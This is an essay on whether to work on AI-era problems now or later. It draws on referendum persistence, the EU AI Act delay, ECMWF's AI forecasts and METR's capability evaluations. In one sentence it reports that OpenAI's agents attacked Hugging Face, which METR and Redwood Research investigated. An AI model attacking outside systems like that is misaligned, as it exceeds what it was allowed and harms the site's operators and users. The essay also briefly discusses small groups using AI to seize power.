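MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons to work now on problems other than AI alignment. They are answering a sceptic who says that if superintelligence is misaligned, nothing else will matter, and if it is aligned, it can solve the remaining problems. They agree that some work should wait. If AI will soon speed up drug discovery dramatically, someone who searches for drugs by hand today makes a difference only until then. Most of their examples of work that can't wait are about rules and agreements.

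Some problems will arrive before AI can help with them. For example, a small group might use systems well short of superintelligence to take over a country or an AI company. Better systems couldn't restore the balance of power later, because the group would control them. MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest delaying some problems until AI can help. Countries could agree, at least for a time, that nobody may send settlement probes beyond the Solar System without wide approval.

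Other problems will arrive late, and the opportunity to deal with them may close before then. Precedents can cause this. Countries are now setting norms for autonomous weapons, which could affect how large their drone armies become. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expected major new agreements about outer space by around 2027, and noted that the last significant one had remained effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years. But for most of those years almost nobody could mine an asteroid, so governments had little reason to reopen the treaty. Its survival therefore doesn't tell us much about how long a space rule would last once obeying it became very expensive for someone.

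Time lags can also close off an opportunity. New treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate. Officials and chief executives typically hold their posts for years, so anyone who wants more responsible people in charge when superintelligence arrives has to start well before then. Even urgent decisions can take weeks. The US Food and Drug Administration held its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the agency may have waited because it has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

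If technology moved ten times faster and politics didn't, technology would change as much in the 30 months it took to pass a law as it now does in 25 years. Parliaments can pass emergency laws within days, but people make worse decisions in a hurry. At ten times the speed, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought that he and his colleagues would have taken a very different and much riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours.

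Another reason is that people agree more easily before they know who will gain. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this the veil of ignorance, a term from political philosophy. Their example is a deal in which the United States and China each promise to share the benefits and respect the other's sovereignty if they develop superintelligence first. They argue that a country would rather be sure of 20 per cent of the world's future resources than have a 20 per cent chance of all of them. Once a country has developed superintelligence first, it no longer has this reason to share.

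Their figures can also show when such a deal stops being attractive. Suppose the winner would keep 80 per cent and the loser would get 20, and a country thinks it has a probability p of winning. With the deal it expects a share of 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p), and without it a share of p. If it cares only about its expected share, it prefers the deal when p is below 0.5. If it values resources by their square root, so that each extra unit is worth less than the last, the condition is

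√0.8·p + √0.2·(1 − p) > p,

which holds up to a p of about 0.81. The deal thus becomes harder to reach well before anyone has won, as soon as one country becomes confident enough that it will. The winner would also have to keep its promise after it no longer needed the other side. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that making such promises credible is very difficult, though they hope AI itself could help.

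They make a similar point about power within a country. Almost everyone in the United States might now agree that no tiny group should be able to seize the government, but as it becomes clearer which people AI will make powerful, those people will have more reason to oppose any restriction.

Finally, early work can change when AI help becomes available, how it behaves and who gets it. The fourth premise of the argument about successors leaves this out. MacAskill and Moorhouse observed in 2025 that British and American civil servants in sensitive posts couldn't easily use the most powerful models available to the public. Governments could change procurement and confidentiality rules now, so that officials don't have to wait for permission to use them in a crisis.

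How AI advisers behave depends partly on model specifications, in which developers set out what their systems should do. Someone has to decide, for example, what a system should do if the President gives it an order that may conflict with the Constitution. If only a few company leaders have superintelligent advice, other people will struggle to hold them accountable, so MacAskill and Moorhouse would promote wider access, with exceptions for dangerous knowledge such as how to make biological weapons. A specification is probably the least secure of these early gains, because the company that wrote it can usually rewrite it without asking anyone.

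MacAskill and Moorhouse of Forethought would mostly leave work on nanotechnology and technologies that shape human preferences until later, although they want at least a few people to become experts in them. They would also postpone legal regimes for living alongside superintelligent agents.

### How long laws last

An early law is worth much less if people would soon repeal it, or would have passed it a few years later anyway. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff measured both possibilities in his dissertation, which Stanford IRiSS's *Zach Freitas-Groff* summarises. He collected the history of more than 800 policies that American states had put to referendums since 1900, in which the vote was within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold.

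Popular laws may last simply because they are popular, so he used close votes. If a measure gets 50.5 per cent of the vote in one state and a similar measure gets 49.5 per cent in another, the difference may be due to something like the weather on polling day. Researchers can then treat the result as nearly random and compare what happened to the measures that passed and those that failed. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

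A narrow win made a policy about 40 percentage points more likely to be in force 20, 40 and 100 years later. After 100 years, just under 80 per cent of narrow winners were in force. So were just under 40 per cent of narrow losers, because their supporters got them passed later. About 40 of every 100 narrow wins therefore still made a difference to the law a century later. The results were similar across subjects and in smaller samples of congressional laws and foreign referendums.

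Starting a campaign may have an even larger effect, because passing a measure already on the ballot makes less difference if its supporters would have tried again after losing. Freitas-Groff estimates that running a successful campaign raises the chance of having the policy later by about 60 percentage points, assuming that winning has the same effect on every attempt. His simulations suggest that the effect of passing a measure with more than 55 per cent support is about a quarter smaller after a century, because such measures would be more likely to pass eventually even after a loss.

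Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, found that supporters of a defeated proposal often try again. They studied 1,640 votes on preserving open land in 1,031 American municipalities between 1988 and 2012. Municipalities that narrowly rejected their first proposal later held about 0.5 more votes, and passed about 0.28 more proposals, than those that narrowly accepted theirs. About half of the second attempts succeeded.

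If each of those later successes made up for one earlier defeat, supporters would recover from about 28 of every 100 narrow defeats, and a narrow win would still make a difference in the other 72. The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. Gill and colleagues' cases are also unusual because most concern money for buying land. Supporters can ask for money again whether they win or lose, and towns usually keep the land they have bought even if voters never approve another purchase.

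Freitas-Groff thinks laws last mainly because people stop paying attention to them after the vote. That could change during an AI transition. If AI systems can search a whole statute book for costly or outdated rules and draft the repeals, being forgotten will no longer protect old laws. Campaigners who lost a close vote could also try again more easily. If only 60 of 100 narrow winners survived and 50 of 100 narrow losers eventually passed, the gap between the two groups would shrink from 40 percentage points to 10.

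AI law may also attract more attention than most of the laws in his sample. He found somewhat less persistence where he expected interest in a policy to grow after the vote, and interest in rules for AI will almost certainly grow if AI becomes more powerful.

A law can also remain in force after the thing it regulates has disappeared. Freitas-Groff suggests that technology may now be more likely than politics to make a policy stop mattering. Vaintrob and West considered a flat obsolescence discount of 10 per cent a year for animal-welfare projects. If we apply that discount here, to count only laws that would still matter, the 40-point gap at 20 years shrinks to about 5 points.

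Faster change alone would not necessarily shrink the gap. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a future in which a century of technological progress happens within ten years. Even if politics sped up just as much, the gap after ten years would still be about 40 points, as Freitas-Groff found after 100. But American states kept holding elections and obeying their constitutions during the century he studied, and nobody has comparable data for a period when such institutions changed.

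### A data-sharing rule from 1996

The Human Genome Project, a public effort from 1990 to 2003 to read the whole human DNA sequence, adopted a rule that lasted longer than the technology it used. In February 1996, about 50 scientists and administrators from five countries met in Bermuda. *A Brief (If Insular) History of the Human Genome Project* recounts that they agreed to release raw data on the internet immediately, without giving themselves early access, and not to seek patents on it.

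*The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the idea of sharing data before publication to biologists who studied the worm *C. elegans*. They had long shared unpublished data to check its quality and coordinate their work, and two of them, John Sulston and Robert Waterston, argued for doing the same with human DNA. By early 1998 the Human Genome Project's funders formally required daily release, whereas a 1992 policy had allowed laboratories six months.

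Some participants feared that their governments or institutions would refuse, and daily release conflicted with policies in Germany, Japan and France that favoured patents and commercial use. Money largely settled the matter. The US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, paid for 90 per cent of the project's human sequencing. This gave them bargaining power that even a well-written draft could not have replaced, and countries that wanted to stay in the project had to make exceptions.

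The rule concerned when to publish a sequence, so it did not depend on the sequencing machines of the 1990s, which laboratories have since replaced. The National Institutes of Health kept requiring fast sharing in its grants after the project ended, and other funders and fields, including the study of proteins, wrote their own versions, which often differ from the original. Maxson Jones and colleagues describe the principles as flexible from the start, and the project revised them several times between 1998 and 2003 so that early users would be fair to the laboratories that produced the data.

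The effect of the Bermuda meeting is harder to judge. Researchers working on yeast and mice also shared data before publication, and public databases in the United States, Europe and Japan already exchanged new sequences every day. Fast sharing might have become normal a few years later without the meeting. But in those years companies and universities could have patented many genes, and a patent typically lasts 20 years. So the meeting's effects may have lasted much longer than the few years by which it brought the norm forward.

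### Rules that lasted only a few years

The EU postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems before they took effect. They cover systems for purposes such as recruitment, credit scoring, education and policing, and companies originally had to comply from 2 August 2026. The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved this date to 2 December 2027, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). For systems built into products such as lifts and medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

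In the law's preamble, legislators attributed the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. When the Commission first proposed the delay, its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen said it was not backing down from the rules, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. The article also cites media reports that large American and European technology companies had lobbied for easier rules. The lobbying may well have contributed to the delay, but Joerg Heidrich, an IT lawyer quoted by The Decoder, thought the 2026 deadline was practically impossible to meet anyway.

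The EU's experience complicates the case for passing a law now and leaving the details to AI-assisted successors. The EU passed its AI law but then lacked the standards companies needed to comply with it. AI may make such standards faster to write, but industry and regulators still have to agree on them. If parliament passes a licensing law next spring without a workable definition of a powerful AI system, it may have to postpone the law two years later.

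The delay will also have lasting effects. High-risk systems that reach the market before the new date fall under the duties only if someone significantly changes their design afterwards, though separate provisions cover systems meant for public authorities. The extra 16 months for recruitment and credit systems therefore mean that more of them may never have to comply. This may matter little if developers keep redesigning their products, as most AI companies do, but it could matter more for a credit-scoring system that a bank leaves unchanged for ten years.

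Some of the changes strengthened the AI Act. Legislators added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. They also restored a requirement that providers register systems they consider exempt from the high-risk rules, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the EU missed an opportunity. She had already argued that the AI Act regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems, and she considers the Omnibus changes more cosmetic than real, mostly a way for the EU to delay. If she is right about the original faults, the Omnibus shows that legislators may reopen a law within two years and still leave its main mistakes in place, perhaps because moving a date is easier than agreeing on new duties.

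At about the same time, Anthropic dropped a voluntary pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The pledge had been part of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety commitments first published in 2023, until version 3.0 took effect in February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

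Anthropic made the pledge when the sacrifice it required was still mostly hypothetical, much as countries might agree to share the benefits of superintelligence before any of them has won the race to build it. Anthropic dropped the pledge as competition increased that sacrifice, which isn't encouraging for such agreements. But Anthropic's pledge was unilateral, whereas countries in a treaty could at least threaten to retaliate if a partner broke it.

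### What keeps a rule in place

Anthropic could drop its pledge without anyone else's vote, whereas the EU needed the Commission, the Parliament and the member states to agree before it could change the AI Act. That was difficult, but they did it only about two years after adopting the law. Leaving the law unchanged would also have caused problems, because companies would have faced duties they had no practical way to meet. Making a rule hard to repeal protects it best when nobody is forced to reconsider it.

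Freitas-Groff's explanation fits this case well. Most of the state laws he studied had no date that forced people to reconsider them, but the AI Act's high-risk duties had a prominent one, which companies and governments watched closely as it approached.

A rule may also create people who want to keep it. *Policy Persistence* (Coate and Morris, 1995) describes how the beneficiaries of a policy respond to it in ways that make it worth more to them later. If a government subsidises a crop, for example, farmers may buy machinery that is useful only for that crop, and will then fight harder to keep the subsidy. On this theory, even a temporary rule can have permanent effects.

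Freitas-Groff found no evidence that this was the usual reason in his data, where policies didn't seem to build their own support over time. It may still matter in particular cases. Biologists who had planned their research around public DNA data had good reason to defend daily release. By contrast, the EU's high-risk duties hadn't started, so few companies had reorganised their work around them. Legislators kept the bans that the AI Act had imposed in February 2025 and added to them, but they softened one existing duty. Organisations used to have to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now they only have to take measures to support such learning.

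Copying made the Bermuda principles more durable because no single decision could end them. If the National Institutes of Health had abandoned fast sharing in 2005, researchers with other funders would still have had to follow those funders' versions. Gill and colleagues cite research suggesting that American states are more likely to adopt a policy after several local governments have done so. Someone deciding where to start might therefore favor a small agreement that others can easily copy over a large one that depends on a single government.

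These explanations rest on very few cases, though. The Bermuda principles are famous partly because they lasted, and many other data-sharing agreements from the 1990s have probably been forgotten. Freitas-Groff's study is better evidence that early adoption can matter for a long time, because he chose the policies he studied without knowing which would survive.

### When an early rule is a mistake

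The strongest objection to making rules early is that bad rules persist too. People today know less about AI than their successors will, so they are more likely to regulate the wrong thing. Freitas-Groff's results suggest that many policies remain in force for reasons unrelated to what voters currently want. Coate and Morris show that persistence can even leave a society with one series of policies when another available series would be better for some people and worse for nobody. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect new ideas during an intelligence explosion that could overturn how people think about these problems.

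Suppose a rule would last 40 years if nobody reconsidered it. People today have a 60 per cent chance of choosing a rule that does one unit of good a year and a 40 per cent chance of choosing one that does one unit of harm, so the expected benefit over 40 years is 8 units. If people wait five years, their AI-assisted successors have a 90 per cent chance of choosing well, and the expected benefit over the remaining 35 years is 28 units, provided they can still get their rule adopted.

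| What people do now | Expected benefit | Waiting is better if the chance of adoption in five years is above |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt a rule with no review | 8 | 29% |
| Adopt a rule and review it after five years, repealing it only if it is harmful | 22 | 79% |
| The same, but half of the good rules also lapse at the review | 11.5 | 41% |

Without a review, the objection is persuasive unless the opportunity is very likely to disappear. A good review weakens the objection because people can keep an early rule that works and limit the damage from one that fails to five years. The example understates the benefit of a review, since successors could also replace a harmful rule with a better one.

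But reviews also put good rules at risk. Freitas-Groff's evidence suggests that laws survive largely because people pay little attention to them, and a review date forces people to pay attention. Companies that dislike a rule can prepare for the date years in advance. Under Coate and Morris's theory, the people who profit from a harmful rule will prepare too, so the review may fail to remove it. The last row of the table is probably more realistic than the middle one, and the actual results could be even worse. If the review repealed every harmful rule but kept fewer than a third of the good ones, people would do better with no review.

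MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest norms for space that are temporary or apply only under a stated condition. For example, a limit on claiming resources in space might start only once the space economy reached 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. More people might agree to such a limit because few would have to give up anything until the problem arose. Agreeing early also keeps some of the advantage of deciding before anyone knows who will gain.

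However, the condition has to be measurable. MacAskill and Moorhouse also propose agreeing in advance on a sign that an intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI systems automating half the work of machine-learning researchers. Companies would have the best data on this, but one that wanted to avoid the consequences could count the work differently. Much depends on the definition. For example, Anthropic reports the share of its AI research that Claude "leads", but a person still supervises and approves that work.

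The EU set fixed dates for its postponed duties instead of tying them to the publication of standards. Companies therefore know when the duties will begin, but legislators may face the same problem again if the standards are late. Tying the duties to the standards would have given anyone who wanted to avoid the duties a reason to delay the standards.

Another reply is to settle how people will decide and leave the decision to them. An international agreement might require broad consent for missions beyond the Solar System without specifying which missions are acceptable. Successors could then use much better analysis than anyone has today, and they wouldn't have to repeal a mistaken answer first. The Bermuda principles were similar, because they governed when laboratories shared sequences but not what they concluded from them.

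Procedures can contain mistakes too. If every country must consent to a mission, one country can block it for ever, and people who benefit from having no missions will defend that veto. Such a rule is safest for activities that can wait, so it would be a poor way to approve a defence against a new disease.

For the licensing law, parliament could start by requiring companies to register their most powerful systems and report accidents, and schedule a review after three years. It could leave the technical thresholds to a regulator with better AI tools. Companies would get used to reporting, and the regulator would have three years of accident reports that no later analyst could recreate. The regulator would also have to produce the thresholds on time, and the EU's standards bodies failed to deliver their work on time.

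## Organisations that continue while their work is replaced

A regulator that issues AI licences could still exist in 2036, with the same name and legal powers, even if AI systems do all the work its staff do today. Institutional continuity means that an organisation, law or office keeps its name and standing through the AI transition, whether or not its work still matters. People can easily mistake this continuity for success, because an organisation may keep holding meetings and publishing reports for years after people have stopped needing them.

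An organisation's standing consists of its legal powers, its reputation and the access that others give it. Its function is the job it does for other people, and its products are the reports, tests, forecasts or datasets it uses to do that job. An AI licensing regulator, for example, gets its standing from an act of parliament. Its function is to keep dangerous AI systems off the market, and its products include technical thresholds and inspection reports. The regulator could replace its thresholds every year without losing its powers or its function. It could also lose its function and keep its powers, for example if developers moved their dangerous systems abroad and it went on licensing harmless ones.

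AI-assisted successors most directly threaten an organisation's products. A founder today may accept that these successors will redo the organisation's first ten reports, as long as it will still have a job to do and people will let it do that job.

### A weather centre that overtook its own forecasts

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces global forecasts for its member states. Its traditional program, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), uses the laws of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will change. The centre also produces ERA5, a record of past weather that combines old observations with a forecasting model to fill in the places and times that nobody measured.

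ERA5 became training data for AI. A machine-learned weather model learns to predict each recorded state of the atmosphere from the one before, then forecasts by repeating that step on its own predictions. Lang and Magnusson report in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that several such models, including FourCastNet, Pangu-Weather and GraphCast, have matched or beaten physics-based forecasts. Pinnington, Prieto Nemesio and Moldovan write in *Operational release of AIFS Single 1.0* that the vast majority of these systems depend on ERA5 and on the IFS's analyses of current weather. ECMWF therefore supplied much of what other groups needed to overtake its best-known product.

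ECMWF then built its own AI model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), and on 25 February 2025 began running it every day alongside the IFS. ECMWF (2025) reported that the AIFS performed up to 20 per cent better on some measures and used about a thousandth of the energy to make a forecast. On 1 July it added a version that produces 51 slightly different forecasts to show the range of weather that might follow (ECMWF, 2025).

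ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* compares the two systems:

| Measure | AIFS compared with the IFS |
|---|---|
| Most variables, at the surface and higher up, to 15 days ahead | Errors 5 to 15 per cent lower |
| Rain and snow | Equally skilful up to a day further ahead |
| Position and track of tropical cyclones | Substantially better |
| Strength of tropical cyclones | Tends to predict storms that are too weak |
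| Grid spacing | 31 km, against 9 km |

ECMWF runs both systems and did the comparison itself, but it has little room to favour either one because anyone can check the forecasts against the weather that followed. According to ECMWF's newsletter, a committee of its users also noted that machine-learned forecasts are more skilful for many variables and change less abruptly from one run to the next.

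Every forecast has to start from an estimate of the present weather, and AI models still mostly get theirs from the older system, the IFS. The IFS also gives much finer detail, since one square of the AIFS grid covers about as much ground as 12 squares of the IFS grid. ECMWF calls the IFS indispensable for that detail and for processes that link the atmosphere with the rest of the Earth system. *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that adding physical constraints to the AIFS substantially improved its forecasts of rain and snow.

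The IFS has kept improving. After an upgrade in late 2024, its skill rose more in 2025 than in any other year for over a decade. A manager who concluded from GraphCast in 2023 that AI would soon make physics-based models obsolete might have cancelled that upgrade. She would have been partly right about the forecasts, but the AI models would have had worse starting conditions.

ECMWF has so far kept its standing and its function while changing its main product. It could judge when to change because it scores its forecasts against the weather every day. A licensing regulator that let AI systems write its inspection reports might learn only after an accident that they were worse than the old ones. ECMWF's future is less secure than its success suggests. If a forecast takes minutes and uses a thousandth of the energy, national weather services may prefer to run their own. For now they would still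 need someone else to supply the starting conditions, but they may not if AI models learn to forecast directly from satellite and ground observations.

### An evaluator that outlived its best-known test

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is an American non-profit that tests what AI systems can do without human help. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, founded it in 2022, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* It is best known for a graph of AI systems' time horizons. To find a system's 50 per cent time horizon, METR gives it software tasks, records which ones it completes, and compares the results with the time skilled people take. A horizon of two hours means METR expects the system to succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The system usually works several times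 faster than the person.

The method works only if some tasks are too hard for the best systems. According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), those systems could by then complete many of the original tasks, most of which took people eight hours or less, and staff were building longer ones. In January METR (2026) raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, in a suite of 228. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the larger suite as nearly saturated.

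With so few hard tasks left, small choices in the analysis mattered more. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent and changed older models' figures less. In May it added a warning to its public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that the suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. At most 31 of the suite's 228 tasks are longer than that, and probably far fewer.

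METR published new evaluations on 20 November, more than six months after the warning. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence from public models about abilities that could speed up AI research. The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review report.

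The replacement suite will also need replacing. If time horizons double every four months, as METR's original graph suggested, they grow eightfold in a year. A year after a suite stops working at 16 hours, a new one would need tasks of about 128 hours, or more than three working weeks each. METR normally times tasks by paying professionals to do them, so each new suite will probably cost more than the last.

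Outsiders have begun to redo METR's analysis. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026), Fithian recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems with a more flexible statistical model. He found that tasks lasting 2 minutes are about as hard for AI as tasks lasting 30 minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

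A month later, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, using code written almost entirely by AI. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were much less certain. If METR's human times were all wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, each horizon would change by a factor of 2.3, so a reported 16 hours could really be 7 or 37.

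One person with AI help reworked a specialist organisation's analysis, which is close to what the argument about successors predicts. But he used METR's data and had to ask METR for more. He suspects that stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, which could distort the doubling time, and he couldn't test this with the public data.

METR's new evaluations also tested whether AI systems could do part of METR's job. Models had to design evaluations, and METR's employees found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's staff may have been harsh in judging work that could replace their own, but the result agrees with what Kirgis and colleagues found when they gave an AI system an open research question. For now, AI can redo METR's calculations more easily than it can decide what METR should measure.

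METR's standing grew while its test was becoming less useful. In 2026 it and another non-profit, Redwood Research, investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Four METR researchers also spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic. They concluded, very roughly, that AI development there, as measured by scores on well-specified tests, was going twice as fast as in earlier years, mainly because of the company's own models. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic has promised six METR staff access much like an employee's.

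The 11-week study depended on Anthropic letting people in, so an outsider could not have done it with better software alone. This dependence also makes METR's standing fragile. Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report, saying it could help competitors, and critics question whether METR can hold a company to account while relying on its cooperation. If Anthropic withdrew access, METR would keep its name but lose much of its ability to check what happens inside the company. A law requiring independent audits would give METR a firmer position, provided the auditors could publish their findings.

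METR also couldn't find enough researchers despite the money it had raised, Barnes told Business Insider. An organisation can thus have more access and more urgent work than ever but too few people to use that access and do the work.

### Whether to build an academic field

An academic field can also have standing. Wild animal welfare science studies how well wild animals live and how people could help them. It is so new that most officials have never heard of it. Wild Animal Initiative, a non-profit that tries to speed up the field's growth, examined whether that work is still worthwhile if transformative AI arrives within 20 years. It defines transformative AI as tools that surpass the most highly trained human minds.

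The organisation's strategy director, who wrote the report, chose 20 years because the field might need roughly that long to become robust and regularly influence decisions about wildlife. The director values a field mainly because it keeps work going after individual scientists lose interest. That persistence would be unnecessary if AI took only a few years to solve problems that would otherwise have taken 50 to 100.

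Building a field also increases the amount of thinking people devote to the subject and gives the subject legitimacy. AI could supply a lot of that thinking, so the director asks how much it would still help to have more scientists. The director suggests that 500 scientists with ten AI assistants each might do quite a bit better than 50 scientists with ten each.

The comparison gives every scientist the same number of assistants, which almost determines the result. If each assistant does as much work as a scientist, the groups have the equivalent of 5,500 and 550 workers, so the larger one keeps its tenfold advantage. But assistants may be far cheaper than scientists. If the 50 scientists could use 109 assistants each, they would also have the equivalent of 5,500 workers, and the other 450 scientists would have added nothing.

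So it matters how many assistants one person can direct, and how much work each one does on its own. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some evidence. The company asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 per cent of their team's staff. If a team's output is proportional to its size, six people with agents do about as much as ten without. Each person's agents then add about two-thirds of a colleague's work, far less than the work of ten colleagues.

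At that rate, no plausible number of assistants would let 50 scientists catch up with 500. But the figure is only a survey answer from people who write code for an AI company, and it may soon be out of date. Between March and October 2026, OpenAI's estimate of how often agents completed two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own rose from 23 to 46 per cent. Even so, the study of a software company by He and colleagues shows that people's attention can stay limited while the number of results multiplies.

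Another difficulty is that a field of 50 scientists can't grow to 500 by next year. At 20 per cent growth a year, that would take about 12 and a half years. After five years the field would have about 124 scientists, so someone who expects AI to transform research by then should compare 124 scientists with 50. That is still a large difference if there is plenty left to study. The director thinks there is, because the subject is broad and hardly anyone has worked on it, which seems a good reason to expect extra people to remain useful.

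Legitimacy is the stronger part of the case. The director expects officials' indifference to remain an obstacle after transformative AI arrives, but a smaller one if they already regard wild animal welfare as a normal subject for research. If AI later makes academic approval worthless, that approval will still have helped to persuade people before then. The director admits to finding this argument "suspiciously convenient" for an academic, and recommends building several kinds of legitimacy. The argument shows that academic approval could be useful whether or not AI later makes it worthless, but not that it is worth pursuing if officials will soon take their advice from AI systems.

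AI could even weaken the field's standing while its work is still needed, the reverse of what happened at ECMWF. Luke Hecht, the organisation's science director, fears that successes in other subjects, such as drug discovery, will make officials trust an AI system's best guess about wild animals. They might then see no reason to pay for studies, even though the system would be guessing from very little data.

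People may also view the field favourably today partly because it has few practical proposals. Conservationists and animal rights advocates mostly want people to leave nature alone, whereas people who focus on wild animal welfare would intervene to reduce suffering when they can do so responsibly. These groups can agree on plenty of research as long as nobody can act on it. If AI suddenly made many interventions possible, they would have to face their disagreement within a few years, and public acceptance of the research would not automatically extend to the interventions. The report therefore recommends more public communication and earlier work on these conflicts if AI is close.

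The director expects AI to speed up computer modelling of animal welfare sooner than fieldwork, because an AI system can write code but can't take a blood sample from a wild animal. Scientists might therefore leave much of the modelling until later and collect physiological data now. But they shouldn't delay work that the rest of the research depends on. For example, a model of how a drought affects the welfare of mice is of little use until somebody has a tested way to measure a mouse's welfare.

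The director would give the modelling high priority if there were no chance of transformative AI, so deferring it means giving up good work now in exchange for better models later. When a reader asked for promising examples of such AI models, a colleague of the director knew of no clear case in which existing tools predicted the results of a conservation measure, but he thought future tools very likely would.

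The report's advice on recruitment is more doubtful. If a few scientists with a lot of AI help could quickly solve the field's conceptual problems, data collection might become the bottleneck. It would then make sense to recruit more people to collect data, even if they thought less about the ideas behind the work. But deciding what counts as a good life for a fish is partly a philosophical problem, and in METR's latest tests, AI was still worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. If the field stopped training people to think about such problems, it might collect excellent data without being able to agree on what the data mean.

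The director sees only a 5 per cent chance that AI will speed things up enough to make academic field-building a mistake. The report cites experts who put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at between 10 and 50 per cent. If the chance is 50 per cent, the director's estimate implies that field-building would be a mistake in about one in ten of the futures in which transformative AI arrives, and if it is 10 per cent, in half of them. The estimate therefore implies much more confidence in field-building under the higher forecast.

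### Saving everything until afterwards

Someone might accept all this and still prefer to wait. AI may change which problems are urgent, what is possible and politically feasible, and even what people value. On this view, an organisation should save its money, keep its options open and make new plans when things have settled down.

Saved money holds its value fairly well. At 5 per cent interest, £1 million becomes about £1.28 million in five years. If AI has also made research ten times as productive by then, the money will buy nearly 13 times as much research, but everyone else's money will also buy ten times as much. Ord assumes that the value of an extra hour falls in proportion to the total work on a topic. On that assumption, these two effects of AI cancel out, and the saver gains only the interest. She does much better if others neglect her topic, and worse if they spend more on it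 than they do now.

Researchers who compare charitable causes have given several replies to this view. The most practical is that a cause loses expertise and money when people stop working on it. If a fifth of an organisation's specialists leave each year and it doesn't replace them, about a third will remain after five years. The organisation may then have to rebuild just when events are moving fastest and other employers want the same people. It could reduce that risk by keeping a small team to maintain contacts and long-running measurements, and saving the rest of its budget.

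Another reply is that some facts will outlast the transition. AI may change which companies sell chicken, but it is less likely to change whether chickens can suffer or what makes them suffer. The researchers admit that someone might breed chickens that suffer less or differently, but say that people who understand today's chickens will notice the change sooner. Knowledge of human psychology and moral philosophy may last even longer. But AI may be able to help people acquire this knowledge by the time they need it.

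They also argue that if people have no idea whether AI will help or harm a project, the two possibilities cancel out and the existing plan remains the best bet. This overlooks that being able to choose later has some value even then, because a saver can wait to see which possibility comes true and pay only for projects that still work.

The same researchers point out that the case for waiting would also undercut work on AI. Future AI systems will differ from today's, as will the companies and laws around them, so an AI policy institute has as much reason to doubt its plans as a hen welfare charity. This is a good answer to anyone who wants to replace the charity with the institute because the future is unpredictable, but it doesn't answer someone who would save the money rather than fund either.

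A commenter objected that the discussion missed the main reason to prefer work on AI, which is that it might be far more important than work on other causes even if that other work keeps nearly all its value. For example, if the staff of a project on hens could do three times as much good on AI, they should switch even though their project would keep 90 per cent of its value through the transition. The researchers replied that they had deliberately studied a narrower question and doubted that work on AI was always so much more valuable.

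The commenter is right that an organisation has to compare its work with the best alternative. Another reader worried that people would settle for showing that their present work wasn't useless, without asking whether they could do much more good elsewhere. But an organisation has to base the comparison on the people and reputation it has. Experts on hens may be much less than three times as useful in AI policy, and farmers' trust in them may not help them there.

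Others proposed a milder claim, that AI removes 50 to 90 per cent of the value of most other work. The researchers agreed that it could make large parts of many projects obsolete, but rejected applying the same reduction to all of them because AI will make some projects more valuable. For example, lack of knowledge is now the main obstacle for a person who wants to build a biological weapon. If AI supplies that knowledge, restrictions on buying the ingredients will matter far more. An organisation that had stayed open and already knew the suppliers would then be more useful.

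Organisations also give their members practice, which they can't save for later. *AI tools for strategic awareness*, from the research group Forethought, sketches a tool that would let people explore the likely results of a decision on demand. A reader with experience of scenario planning, in which a group works through several possible futures, replied that the main benefit often comes from getting the right people to think about the future together. The reader added that how often anyone reads the resulting report is a different question.

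The reader feared that if AI wrote the scenarios, leaders might get worse at imagining futures for themselves and feel less close to the people who will live in them. They might also consider fewer options, because nobody with detailed knowledge of the organisation would have taken part. The reader drew on professional experience, including of the British civil service, where many senior officials are trained in such methods, but cited no measurement of whether they decide better afterwards. A ministry could keep most of the benefit by having AI draft the scenarios and its officials debate them.
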